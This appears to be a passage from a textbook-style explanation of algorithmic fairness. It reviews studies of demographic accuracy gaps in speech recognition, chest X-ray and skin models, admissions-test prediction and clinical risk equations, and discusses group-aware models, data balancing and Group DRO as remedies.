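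A plausible cause of the accuracy gap is that the training data included too few darker-skinned women. They made up only 4.4% and 7.4% of the people in two existing face benchmarks, although this does not show what the three companies trained on. Another possible cause is poorer image quality. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that default camera settings suit lighter skin, and that poorly exposed faces are harder to analyse.

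Two years later, in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched 2,141 clips from each group by clip length and the speaker's age and gender. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a system substitutes, omits or inserts, divided by the number of words in a human transcript. The rate averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and it exceeded 50% in 23% of the clips from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

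Vocabulary did not explain the gap, because the systems' vocabularies included at least 98% of the words that each group used. Grammar did not seem to explain it either. Three public language models, which predict each word from the words before it, predicted the Black speakers' sentences better on average. But when Black and white speakers said exactly the same short phrase, such as "and my mother was a", the error rate was about twice as high for Black speakers. Microsoft's system, the most accurate, had an error rate of 13% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers. Koenecke and colleagues conclude that the problem lies mainly in how the systems process sound, and that the companies probably trained them on too few recordings of Black speakers.

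The white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so regional accents may account for part of the gap. However, the systems made more errors on clips with more features of African American English. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few such features, the median error rate was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento.

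Matching the phrases rules out differences in what people said, but it does not test for covariate shift. The matched phrases are different sounds with the same label, but a test would need to check whether the same sound has the same label in every group.

### When the same sound means different words

Speakers of African American English often drop a consonant at the end of a word, so that "cold" sounds like "coal". Suppose that "cold" is three times as common as "coal" in both groups' speech, and that speakers drop the "d" 10% of the time in group 0 and 60% of the time in group 1. When someone in group 0 says what sounds like "coal", the chance that they mean "cold" is 0.3/1.3, or 23%. In group 1, it is 1.8/2.8, or 64%. The best transcription is therefore "coal" for group 0 and "cold" for group 1, and a group-blind system given only this word would have to output the less likely word for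 one of the groups.

Longer recordings make such conflicts rarer. The surrounding words usually show whether the speaker is talking about fuel or the weather, and the rest of the accent suggests how likely the speaker is to drop a "d". Few whole recordings could equally well come from either group, so a group-blind model loses little accuracy.

In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) measured how dropped consonants affected the accuracy of five speech recognisers on 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. Dropping a consonant mainly caused errors in the word itself. The effect on the error rate for the whole utterance was small, and statistically significant in only one system. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", had a larger effect. Homophones created by dropped consonants therefore probably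 explain little of a gap as large as the one in 2020.

Mojarad and Tang also cite earlier work on "be comin'", a phrase that describes a habit and that a system may transcribe as "became". Larger or better-trained versions of the same recogniser made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either dropped consonants or missing verbs.

### Audits of current speech recognisers

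In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight data sets of accented English. For each data set, they compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and southern British English, to 26 points, between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream American English. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight data sets. Choosing the worst accent after seeing the results exaggerates the gaps somewhat, especially in data sets with more than 20 accents.

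Newer systems were sometimes much worse. On one set of short sentences read by people with a Nkore (Ugandan) accent, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 points higher than an earlier version of OpenAI's Whisper did. Both systems processed the same recordings, so ambiguous sounds cannot explain the difference. Developers may not notice such failures, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the systems' technical reports used data meant to cover several accents.

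The review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* cites a study of home visits in which an Amazon service had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients.

Gender gaps seem to be smaller. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) finds little evidence that accuracy differs systematically between men and women in models that transcribe individual speech sounds instead of words. Homophones should matter less for these models because the correct label is the sound itself. Accuracy still differed for the youngest speakers in recordings of African Americans, which again suggests that the models have trouble recognizing the sounds.

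In real recordings, groups may also differ in what they say and which microphones they use. To avoid this, *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) used a speech synthesiser to read 120 sentences in 24 voices that varied by gender, age and accent. The study measured how much ten speech models mixed information about the voice with information about the words. Models that mixed the two more also had larger differences in output between groups. A small add-on, trained on balanced data to separate the two kinds of information, roughly halved these differences. This suggests that much of the gap was avoidable without a separate model for each group, although synthetic accents may lack some of the ambiguities of real ones.

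### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

Recent audits of chest X-ray models have found small accuracy gaps between men and women but larger ones between age groups. They usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with a disease gets a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In *CLARiTy* (2025), which tested two versions of a model on 25,595 images, the AUC differed by at most 0.003 between the sexes. For patients under 40, it was 0.75 and 0.77 in the two versions, compared with 0.81 and 0.82 for those aged 40 to 59.

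*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports the best results for middle-aged patients, in three data sets, but its model was consistently more accurate for men than for women. The paper links the gaps to the groups' shares of the training data. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), a model that detects enlarged hearts had only slight gaps between demographic groups.

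Covariate shift is a less plausible assumption for diagnoses than for transcripts. Several of the diseases in *CLARiTy* are less common in patients under 40, so the same faint shadow is less likely to indicate disease in a younger patient than in an older one. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) therefore resamples its test images so that each disease is equally common in every group. This makes the comparison fairer, but it does not correct for differences in how advanced the disease is. The same study counts uncertain diagnoses as negative. If radiologists are more often uncertain about one group's images, this rule alone can make the recorded labelling functions differ between groups.

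In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) use skin lesions to explain when group membership matters for a diagnosis. Some features of a photograph come from the lesion, and others, such as pigmentation, from the patient's group. If pigmentation adds no information about the diagnosis once the lesion's appearance is known, a well-trained model does not need it. But pigmentation becomes informative if the disease is more common in one group or looks different on different skin, or if doctors label the same lesion differently depending on the patient.

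Training a model to discard group information provably cannot help if new patients come from the same population as the training data. An ordinary model already ignores pigmentation if it is irrelevant, and discarding it makes predictions worse if it is relevant. The method can help only when the training data contain a bias that will be absent when the model is used, such as doctors missing more cases in one group.

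### Why a group-blind image model may not be blind

A neural network can often tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, which most people cannot do. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, trained networks to predict group membership from five sets of medical images. The table gives the AUC for each group.

| Images | Group to predict | AUC |
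|---|---|---|
| Retinas | Sex | 0.64 |
| Retinas | Aged 60 or over | 0.81 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 0.72 |
| Skin lesions | Aged 60 or over | 0.80 |
| Skin conditions | Darker skin type | 0.89 |
| Chest X-rays, two data sets | Aged 60 or over | 0.92 and 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, two data sets | White or non-white | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| Chest X-rays, two data sets | Sex | 0.98 and 0.99 |

If an image shows that the patient is almost certainly a woman, a pooled model's prediction will be close to the labelling function for women. The model can therefore make different predictions for men and women, as if it had received their sex as an input.

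Inferring a patient's group from the image can be harmful when one group's labels are wrong. Suppose that the true chance of disease at some x is 0.6 in two equally large groups, but doctors miss a quarter of the cases in group 1, so the recorded chance is 0.45 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 2. If the image does not reveal the group, a pooled model predicts 0.525 for everyone, which still gives a "yes" at a threshold of one half. If the image does reveal the group, the model predicts 0.45 for group 1, which gives a "no" because of the cases the doctors missed.

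Jones and colleagues tested this by changing a quarter of one group's positive training labels to negative, then measuring accuracy on the original labels. Where the AUC for predicting the group was below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. At higher AUCs, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group, while the other group was mostly unharmed. However, all the AUCs above 0.9 came from chest X-rays and all those below it came from other images, so differences between image types could explain part of this pattern.

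They also checked how much group information the disease models had stored. They froze all but the last layer of each model and retrained that layer to predict the group. Models trained on the altered labels stored more group information when the images contained more of it. With the original labels, the amount stored was not significantly related to the amount in the images, as expected under covariate shift.

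### Changing a group's share of the training data

If two groups share a labelling function and the model is flexible enough, adding records from one group should not make the model less accurate for the other. The new records may improve accuracy considerably for the group they come from if the model has seen few similar inputs, but they may barely improve it if the other group's records already cover those inputs.

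Early work on chest X-rays suggested that a group's share of the training data matters a lot for accuracy. According to *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2023), Larrazabal and colleagues found that models were more accurate for women when women made up more of the training set, and likewise for men. *CheXclusion* (2020) found the smallest gaps in sensitivity when it combined three data sets. But later studies found that accuracy for women sometimes stayed the same or fell as their share increased.

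Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested how a group's share of the training data affects accuracy for that group, using chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. They trained a model on a random sample, then retrained its last layer on data sets of a fixed size in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. That group's accuracy changed by between zero and about 14 percentage points. The share made no difference for old and young patients' chest X-rays. For skin images, the clinic or archive they came from mattered much more.

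Their explanation is that a group's share matters when the model represents the two groups differently. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the groups' internal representations among people with the same label. When two versions of the last layer use the same representations, their accuracies on a group can differ by at most

2ε + the difference in their overall accuracy.

Each version's accuracy on the group is within ε of its overall accuracy. This holds for balanced accuracy, which Alloula and colleagues use in their experiments, and for ordinary accuracy when base rates are equal. They generally measured larger distances between types of image than between demographic groups. In two large radiology models, balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing it by imaging view or procedure raised accuracy by two or three points.

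These experiments underestimate the effect of training a model without any data from a group, because the initial random sample included every group. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the effects followed the same pattern but were stronger.

A similar experiment on speech recognition found no clear benefit to a group from training on more of its own recordings. ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, retrained a small version of Whisper on 2,671 audiobook chapters, varying the share read by women. The table shows some of the results.

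| Share of chapters read by women | Word error rate, women | Word error rate, men |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 11.7% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| 70% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

Retraining Whisper only on men's speech reduced the error rate for women by more than three points. A straight line fitted across all eleven shares of women in the retraining data, from 0% to 100%, shows almost no change in the error rate for women (a rise of 0.2 points, standard error 0.7) and a rise of 1.0 point for men (standard error 0.8). ElGhazaly and colleagues suggest that a share of 60–70% women works best, but error rates jump by more than two points between 70% and 80%, which looks more like random variation between training runs. Whisper's training data before the experiment also included many women's voices.

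Both experiments keep the total amount of data fixed, so adding one group's records means removing the other's. Any harm to the other group could therefore come from having fewer of its own records rather than from a conflict between labelling functions. If the inputs reveal the group, finding no harm is weak evidence for covariate shift. Good accuracy on a group the model has never seen is stronger evidence, because the model must have learned to label that group's inputs from other people's data.

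Targeted data can help when a group is underrepresented in the training data. In *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023), retraining a recogniser on selected African American English speech reduced its error rate for that dialect by 7.7% and the gap with mainstream American English by 38.9%, both in relative terms. But balanced training data does not guarantee equal accuracy. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish in which a recogniser trained on equal amounts of each dialect still performed better on some than on others.

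Hospital records, by contrast, often leave out causes of the outcome. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) added intensive-care records from other hospitals to a model's training data. For one hospital, every added source improved accuracy for Black and white patients but reduced it for patients of other ethnicities.

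## Disease risk and test scores, with and without group membership

Admissions tests and medical records omit some of the factors that affect a student's grades or a patient's risk of disease. People with the same recorded features can therefore have different outcomes, and these may differ on average between groups, as they did for the borrowers with unequal savings. Psychologists who study tests have looked for such group differences since the 1960s and call them differential prediction or predictive bias.

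### Cleary's comparison of regression lines

Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, compared Black and White students at three racially integrated American colleges by fitting regression lines that predicted grades from scores on the SAT, an admissions test. Cleary defined the test as biased for a group if the line fitted to everyone predicts grades that are consistently too high or too low for that group.

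At two colleges in the east, the regression lines for Black and White students did not differ significantly. At one in the southwest they did, and the predictions were too high for Black students. Cleary concluded that the test was slightly biased in their favour at that college.

The results at the eastern colleges are weak evidence that the lines were equal, because few Black students attended them. Most colleges also kept no record of race, so judges classified students from their identification photographs.

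Cleary's 1968 article on the same subject became the standard reference for the method. Analysts now usually compare a group-blind line, group-aware lines that differ only in intercept, and separate lines that can also differ in slope.

A regression line gives the average grade at each score, so it plays the same role as a labelling function does for a yes/no label. Having the same line in both groups does not quite guarantee covariate shift, because grades could still vary more around the line in one group.

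### Grades at 176 colleges

The largest comparison uses College Board records of students who entered 176 colleges between 2006 and 2008. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2016), in *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, predicted first-year grades from high-school grades and three SAT scores. They fitted separate equations for each college's entrants in each year, then averaged the results.

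The table shows how much the groups' grades differed among students with average scores. Grades run from 0 to 4, and a B+ is about 0.3 higher than a B. The ranges are calculated from the reported spread between cohorts, excluding sampling noise, and assume the differences follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | Students | Average difference | Range for about 95% of cohorts | Cohorts with a significant difference |
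|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 257,336 and 220,433 | +0.15 | +0.05 to +0.26 | 81% |
| Black minus White | 29,734 and 304,372 | −0.19 | −0.37 to −0.01 | 62% |
| Hispanic minus White | 35,681 and 308,818 | −0.10 | −0.25 to +0.04 | 41% |

A group-blind equation therefore predicts grades that are too low for women and, on average, too high for Black and Hispanic students. In each comparison, the error is larger for the group with fewer students. Women are 54% of the records, so the equation would be about 0.07 points too low for them and 0.08 too high for men. Black students are 9% of the students in the Black–White comparison, so the equation would be about 0.17 points too high for them and 0.02 too low for White students. These figures assume that each group's share is similar at every score.

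The slopes differ too. Among students with the same SAT scores, one extra point in high-school grades predicts college grades 0.46 points higher for White students and 0.32 points higher for Black students. The gap in predicted college grades between the two groups is therefore about 0.05 points when their high-school grades are one point below average, and 0.33 points when they are one point above.

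Mattern and Patterson, the College Board employees who compiled the records, had described differential prediction as minimal, which is understandable given the overall fit. Adding gender and its interactions to the equation raises the correlation between predicted and actual grades only from 0.565 to 0.579, and adding race raises it from 0.563 to 0.574. But these correlations are calculated over all students, so they are a poor measure of the errors for a small group.

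Aguinis and colleagues object that averaging also hides differences between colleges. Predicted grades for Black and White students with average scores were almost identical in one cohort but differed by half a point in another. After accounting for sample size, the range of scores and other statistical causes, they still found variation between colleges in most of the differences they tested. Even so, the ranges in the table suggest that the error for women has the same direction at nearly every college, as does the error for Black students, at least among students with average scores.

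A later paper, *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* (Aguinis and Culpepper, 2023), combined the four predictors into a single score and compared the three types of equation. Separate lines fitted best in all 247 Black–White cohorts and all 264 Hispanic–White cohorts, even after a penalty for the extra coefficients. This is strong evidence against identical lines, but the penalty is milder than a conventional significance test, and the result does not show how far apart the lines are. Dahlke and Sackett, whose work the paper criticises, measured the differences and concluded that they were small and mostly favoured underrepresented groups.

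### How much unreliable tests can explain

A noisy score can produce different regression lines even when the true ability it measures predicts grades equally well in both groups, as in the earlier calculation with noisy readings. Aguinis and Culpepper derive the size of this effect. Let r be the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in ability. If r and the effect of true ability are the same in both groups, and no omitted causes are involved, the intercepts differ by

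(effect of true ability on grades) · (1 − r) · (difference in the groups' average ability).

The three SAT scores had a reliability of about 0.9. In one of Aguinis and Culpepper's simulations, the outcome rises by 0.5 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability, and the groups are 0.8 standard deviations apart. With those values and a reliability of 0.9, noise would produce a difference of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.04 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of grades is about 0.7 points, that is 0.03 points, or roughly a sixth of the 0.19-point gap for Black students. High-school grades are less reliable, at 0.82, so the combined effect may be somewhat larger, but noise is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

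Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2010), in *Revival of test bias research in preemployment testing*, simulated more than three million combinations of conditions, including different levels of reliability. They found that the usual comparison of regression lines tends to miss differences in slope and to find intercept differences favouring minority groups where none exist. These errors weaken older conclusions based on small samples, but they are less of a concern for the College Board study, which found clear differences in slope.

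Influences on grades that test scores don't measure may matter more. Groups may take courses of different difficulty or receive different amounts of mentoring. Another proposed cause is stereotype threat, in which anxiety about confirming a stereotype lowers a person's test score. If it affected only the test, the predicted grades would be too low for the stereotyped group. That fits the results for women but not for Black students, unless similar pressures also lower their college grades.

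The data also include only students who enrolled, and they omit application essays. If a college gave essays more weight in one group than in the other, that alone can make the lines differ between groups, as with the loan officers who saw applicants' references.

### The dispute over job performance

Studies of job performance have a similar problem because they include only people who were hired. Employees' test scores usually vary less than applicants' scores, so the gap between groups may also be smaller among employees. Researchers disagree about how to correct for this.

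According to Aguinis and Culpepper, Berry and colleagues analysed 305 samples in 2020 and concluded that cognitive tests often underpredict the job performance of Hispanic applicants. In 2023, Sackett, Zhang and Berry analysed 119 studies of a single test battery and concluded that tests overpredict it, depending on the corrections. They used a test score gap of 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.83 in the earlier study, and did not correct their figure for the missing applicants.

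The small difference between a score gap of 0.76 and one of 0.83 standard deviations can determine whether the test overpredicts or underpredicts Hispanic employees' performance. Suppose performance rises by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of test score, and Hispanic employees perform on average 0.24 standard deviations below White employees. A score gap of 0.76 predicts a performance gap of 0.228, which is smaller than the actual gap, so the test overpredicts Hispanic employees' performance. A score gap of 0.83 predicts a performance gap of 0.249, which is larger than the actual gap, so the test underpredicts their performance.

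Sackett and colleagues defended their choice on the grounds that most of the studies tested existing employees and showed no sign of a reduced score gap. Oh and colleagues replied that unless employers had hired at random, they had still selected those employees somehow. Sackett and colleagues answered that a correction requires data on the original applicants, which are typically unavailable. The direction of the error for Hispanic workers therefore remains uncertain.

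### Cancer recurrence with and without race

Medical researchers have compared group-blind, group-aware and split models on outcomes that the recorded features predict only partly. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* is one of the most complete comparisons. In it, Khor and colleagues followed 4,230 patients in Southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013. They predicted the risk of recurrence within three years from features such as age and the stage of the tumour, using four models:

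- a group-blind model
- a group-aware model in which the effect of race could vary with cancer stage
- a group-aware model in which it could vary with every feature
- split models for each racial or ethnic group.

The group-blind model was well calibrated overall but not for Black patients. Its calibration slope for them was 1.51 (confidence interval 1.08 to 1.93), where 1 is ideal, so its predictions were too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. The simpler group-aware model reduced the slope to 1.09 (0.76 to 1.45), though the two intervals overlap considerably.

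Khor and colleagues then counted errors at a risk threshold of 5%, above which a patient might get closer follow-up. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the error and recurrence rates.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,249 | 554 | 937 | 490 |
| Recurrence within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Recurrences missed, group-blind | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
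| Recurrences missed, group-aware | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, group-blind | 69% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| False alarms, group-aware | 64% | 75% | 76% | 82% |
| Patients above the threshold, group-blind | 72% | 69% | 72% | 68% |
| Patients above the threshold, group-aware | 67% | 77% | 78% | 84% |

Adding race changed many decisions, including those for at least 16% of Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but it mostly moved errors from one group to another. The group-blind model missed about 7 recurrences among White patients and 27 among the others, while the group-aware model missed about 17 in each group, so the total stayed at about 34. The numbers are also small, with the fall from 10.0% to 1.6% among Asian and Pacific Islander patients representing about five people.

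Khor and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which rises with each recurrence found and falls with each false alarm. At a 5% threshold, one recurrence found offsets 19 false alarms. Adding race raised net benefit, measured as a share of the highest achievable value, from 65.7% to 67.5% for Asian and Pacific Islander patients and from 65.2% to 66.2% for Hispanic patients. Net benefit fell from 72.5% to 70.9% for Black patients and from 62.7% to 60.4% for White patients. Giving every Hispanic patient closer follow-up would have scored 67.5%, more than any of the models did for that group.

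The study therefore supports including race if the aim is to improve calibration for Black patients or to spread missed recurrences more evenly. It gives less support to the idea that including race improves decisions overall. The more complex models did no better. Split models ranked patients less accurately in every group than the group-blind model did, probably because the smaller groups had too few recurrences, with only about 61 among Asian and Pacific Islander patients.

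### Family history that predicts in only one group

Zink and colleagues studied the ten-year risk of colorectal cancer among 53,805 Black and 24,031 White adults in the southeastern United States. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of the disease (5.9% vs. 8.4%) and more likely not to know their family history (7.2% vs. 4.4%), although their rate of colorectal cancer was slightly higher.

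In the group-blind model, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.26 for everyone. When Zink and colleagues let this effect vary by race, the multiplier was 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. The group-blind model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. The group-aware model was better calibrated for both groups.

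Adding race to the model barely improved its ranking of participants by risk. The AUC rose from 0.606 to 0.613 overall and from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants. But Black participants went from 66.1% to 74.4% of the half with the highest predicted risk, so at least 8% of all participants must have moved into or out of that half. That could matter a great deal if doctors used the model to decide whom to screen.

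Unreliable family histories explain only part of this shift. Among people who reported no known family history, Black participants had 1.38 times the odds of cancer that White participants had. If 8.4% of Black participants had a family history that raised their odds by 80%, and none of it was recorded, the group's average odds would be only about 7% higher as a result. Most of the 38% difference must have other causes, and Zink and colleagues mention screening, access to care and the environment. The difference remained when they added education, income and insurance to the model.

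*Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* reports a similar pattern for advanced growths in the bowel. Feature selection kept family history in the model for European Americans but not in the one for African Americans, and the two models shared only age and years of smoking. Feature selection can drop a useful feature by chance when samples are limited, so this is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether a feature's effect differs between the groups.

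### Better predictions, few changed decisions

A group-blind model can be badly calibrated and still lead to nearly the same decisions. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk for about 18,000 American adults from age and body mass index, with and without race. Among Asian Americans with a 1% risk under the group-blind model, about 2% had diabetes. Among White Americans with a predicted risk of 2%, just under 1.5% had it. The model also underestimated risk for Black and Hispanic Americans. Adding ten more features, including waist size, family history and income, did not remove these errors.

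Yet at a screening threshold of about 1.5%, most people got the same recommendation from both models: 84% of Asian Americans, 93% of White Americans, 96% of Hispanic Americans and 97% of Black Americans.

The remaining errors also cause only small losses, because the threshold is the risk at which the benefits of screening equal its costs. Coots and colleagues set the cost of screening at 1 and the benefit of finding a case at 70. For someone with a 2% risk, screening is worth 70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.4. If screening costs $100, including the patient's time, failing to screen this person loses $40. Adding race was worth about $1.50 per person on average, but nearly $8 per Asian American and almost nothing per Black or Hispanic American.

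*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) applies the same argument to three other diseases. The gains are in units of net benefit, where 1 is the value of treating or screening one person who has or will develop the disease, before subtracting the cost.

| Decision | Same recommendation with and without race | Net benefit per 10,000 people without race | Gain from adding race |
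|---|---|---|---|
| Statins to prevent heart disease | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| Scans for lung cancer | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The group-blind predictions considerably underestimated Black Americans' risk of heart disease and lung cancer, but no racial or ethnic group gained more than 17 per 10,000 from including race and ethnicity for any of the diseases.

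These calculations treat the group-aware models' predictions as true. Coots and colleagues computed group-blind predictions by averaging the group-aware ones, weighted by each group's share of people with the same features, rather than by training new models. This is the formula for a pooled model. Under these assumptions, adding race can never make a decision worse. Khor and colleagues compared predictions with actual recurrences and found that adding race sometimes did make decisions worse. Adding race might also improve a newly trained group-blind model with better features less than these averages suggest.

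The gains are also small only when everyone above the point of indifference can get treatment. If statins were limited to people with a heart-disease risk above 12%, roughly the riskiest quarter, patients just below the cut-off would miss out on substantial benefits. Adding race would then gain about 80 per 10,000 for Black Americans, on top of the 533 gained without it. A clinic that offers a cheap test to everyone who would benefit therefore has much less reason to use race than one that is rationing a treatment.

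### Race in kidney, lung and heart equations

Many clinical equations used race until recently. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021) explains that the developers of a standard kidney equation added race because their estimates of kidney function were consistently too low for Black patients. The adjustment corrected that average error, but it also caused the delays in diagnosis and transplants mentioned earlier. Suppose a clinic refers patients for transplant evaluation when their estimated function is 20 or lower. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would qualify, but the equation's 16% increase for Black patients raises the estimate to 21, which is above the cutoff.

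Removing race also has drawbacks. According to Khor and colleagues, studies found that leaving it out of the kidney equation led to lower estimates, relative to true kidney function, for Black patients than for White patients. It also made the racial gap in kidney failure at a given estimate look smaller, which could draw attention away from a real disparity. They also report that researchers have sometimes replaced race with other clinical factors without losing accuracy in any group. They cite work on urinary tract infections in children and on kidney function, where a second blood marker can supplement the usual one.

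Replacing race in this way reduces the labelling disagreement, whereas deleting race from an existing equation only hides it. Coots and colleagues prefer training a new model and looking for additional features, and they cite the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations for heart disease, which leave out race, as an example. Their estimate that 98% of statin decisions would stay the same applies to an older equation with race averaged out, not to PREVENT.

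*Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) proposes a systematic search for individual characteristics that explain the differences between racial groups, and applies it to lung function. It uses data on 156,526 people in Britain and 3,367 in the United States, all aged 40 to 80 with no history of smoking or lung disease. The method builds models that use the characteristics it finds instead of race, and tests them on both populations.

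The data also show how poorly a racial category can describe the people in it. After adjustment for age and sex, lung measurements for people of "other or unknown" race were 445 millilitres below the reference in the British data and 695 millilitres below it in the American data. A correction estimated in one country would be wrong by 250 millilitres in the other, probably because the category contains different people in each.

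In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a physician who supports the new heart guidelines describes having to classify patients as "Black, White, or other", sometimes by guessing. A patient whose parents belong to different groups could get a different risk estimate depending on which group the doctor chooses.

People who defend using race in clinical models often agree that it is a proxy for other factors. Khor and colleagues, who favour including race, note that doing so does not fix the underlying differences in risk. They distinguish between treating people with the same clinical features alike, which favours leaving race out, and giving disadvantaged groups the care they need to reach similar outcomes, which can favour including it. They cite simulations of lung and breast cancer screening in which using race made more people in high-risk groups eligible.

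Adding race to a model can raise or lower a group's priority for care, depending on the outcome the model predicts. Black women in the United States are less likely than White women to develop breast cancer, but their death rate from it is 40% higher. Adding race could therefore lower Black women's priority if the model predicts who will develop the disease, but raise it if the model predicts who will die from it. Coots and colleagues also warn that adding race can increase errors if the groups differ in how doctors diagnose or record the disease rather than in how common it is.

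Even deciding whether a model needs race requires accurate records of it. Patients' race is commonly guessed from other information, and according to *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), errors in these guesses distort estimates of how a model performs in each group. Suppose two groups are equally common among people with the same features, and one has a disease risk 10 percentage points higher. If a fifth of each group's members are randomly recorded as belonging to the other, the difference appears to be only 6 points. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes an audit of models for 112,077 colorectal surgery patients. The only group to fail a common fairness test was "Other", which may have included patients whose race was recorded wrongly.

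## What to change when a pooled model fails one group

A change to the model helps a group only if it addresses the cause of that group's errors. Adding group membership as an input is useful when the groups' labelling functions differ, but it does little for a speech recogniser trained on too few recordings of one group's accent.

| What the analyst finds | Change most likely to help |
|---|---|
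| The labelling functions agree, but the model fits one group poorly | A more flexible model, or more records from that group |
| The labelling functions agree, but one group's outcomes are noisier | New features that predict the outcome better |
| The labelling functions differ | The missing features or, failing that, group membership or split models |
| One group's recorded labels are wrong | Corrected labels, or a different label |

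If the groups share a labelling function, the developer can train models on growing samples of the poorly served group's records. If that group's loss is still falling when the sample includes every record, collecting more should help. If the loss has levelled off but drops under a more flexible model, the original model was too simple, like a straight line fitted to a curve. Importance weighting can also help a simple model, though it makes the estimates noisier. If none of this helps, the remaining errors are probably noise.

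If the labelling functions differ, the best change is to record whatever explains the difference, such as borrowers' savings. This also improves predictions within each group, and the model can stay group-blind. When nobody can measure the missing features, group membership can stand in for them. In the unequal low/high population, group 1's odds of a positive label are six times group 0's at both feature values, so a group-aware logistic regression needs only one extra coefficient, log 6 ≈ 1.79, to give everyone the correct probability. If a feature predicts the label better in one group than in the other, as family history does for colorectal cancer, the developer must add terms that multiply group membership by that feature, or train a separate model for each group. Separate models work with any learning algorithm, and Dwork and colleagues add records from other groups to the training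 data for small groups.

When groups have conflicting labelling functions, the group a pooled model fails can depend on which one happens to have fewer records. *Fairness without Harm* (Ustun, Liu and Parkes, 2019) gives an example in which two groups have opposite labelling patterns, with 604 records from group A and 600 from group B. Separate models misclassify 33% of each group. The pooled model follows the slightly larger group, so it misclassifies 33% of group A and 67% of group B. Requiring equal accuracy gives both groups an error rate of 50%, which is still worse for each group than having its own model.

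When one group's labels are wrong, as in the chest X-ray experiments, giving the model group membership can do harm because it lets the model reproduce the labelling errors in full.

### Training for the worst-off group

A developer who cannot use group membership for predictions may still be able to use it in training. The standard method, group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. It chooses among group-blind models, so it can change how the error caused by blindness is divided between groups but cannot remove it. When group 1 makes up 10% of the unequal low/high population, Group DRO gives the same model as counting each group 1 record nine times.

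Group DRO protects only the groups the developer names. Suppose three equally large groups have the same features, and their chances of a positive label at some x are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. A pooled model predicts 0.5. If the developer knows only about the first two groups and minimises the larger of their excess losses, the model predicts 0.3, and its error for the third group rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

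Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. In any population with at least two groups, there is some group such that, when it is left out, either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups or Group DRO could choose a model that is worse for the omitted group than the model from ordinary training. This does not mean that leaving out a group always harms it.

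Their own method, MARLA, needs no group labels:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. On held-out records, give more weight to those whose true label the network considered unlikely.
3. Find the few directions in the network's internal representation along which these records vary most.
4. Learn a small correction to the outputs that depends only on those directions.

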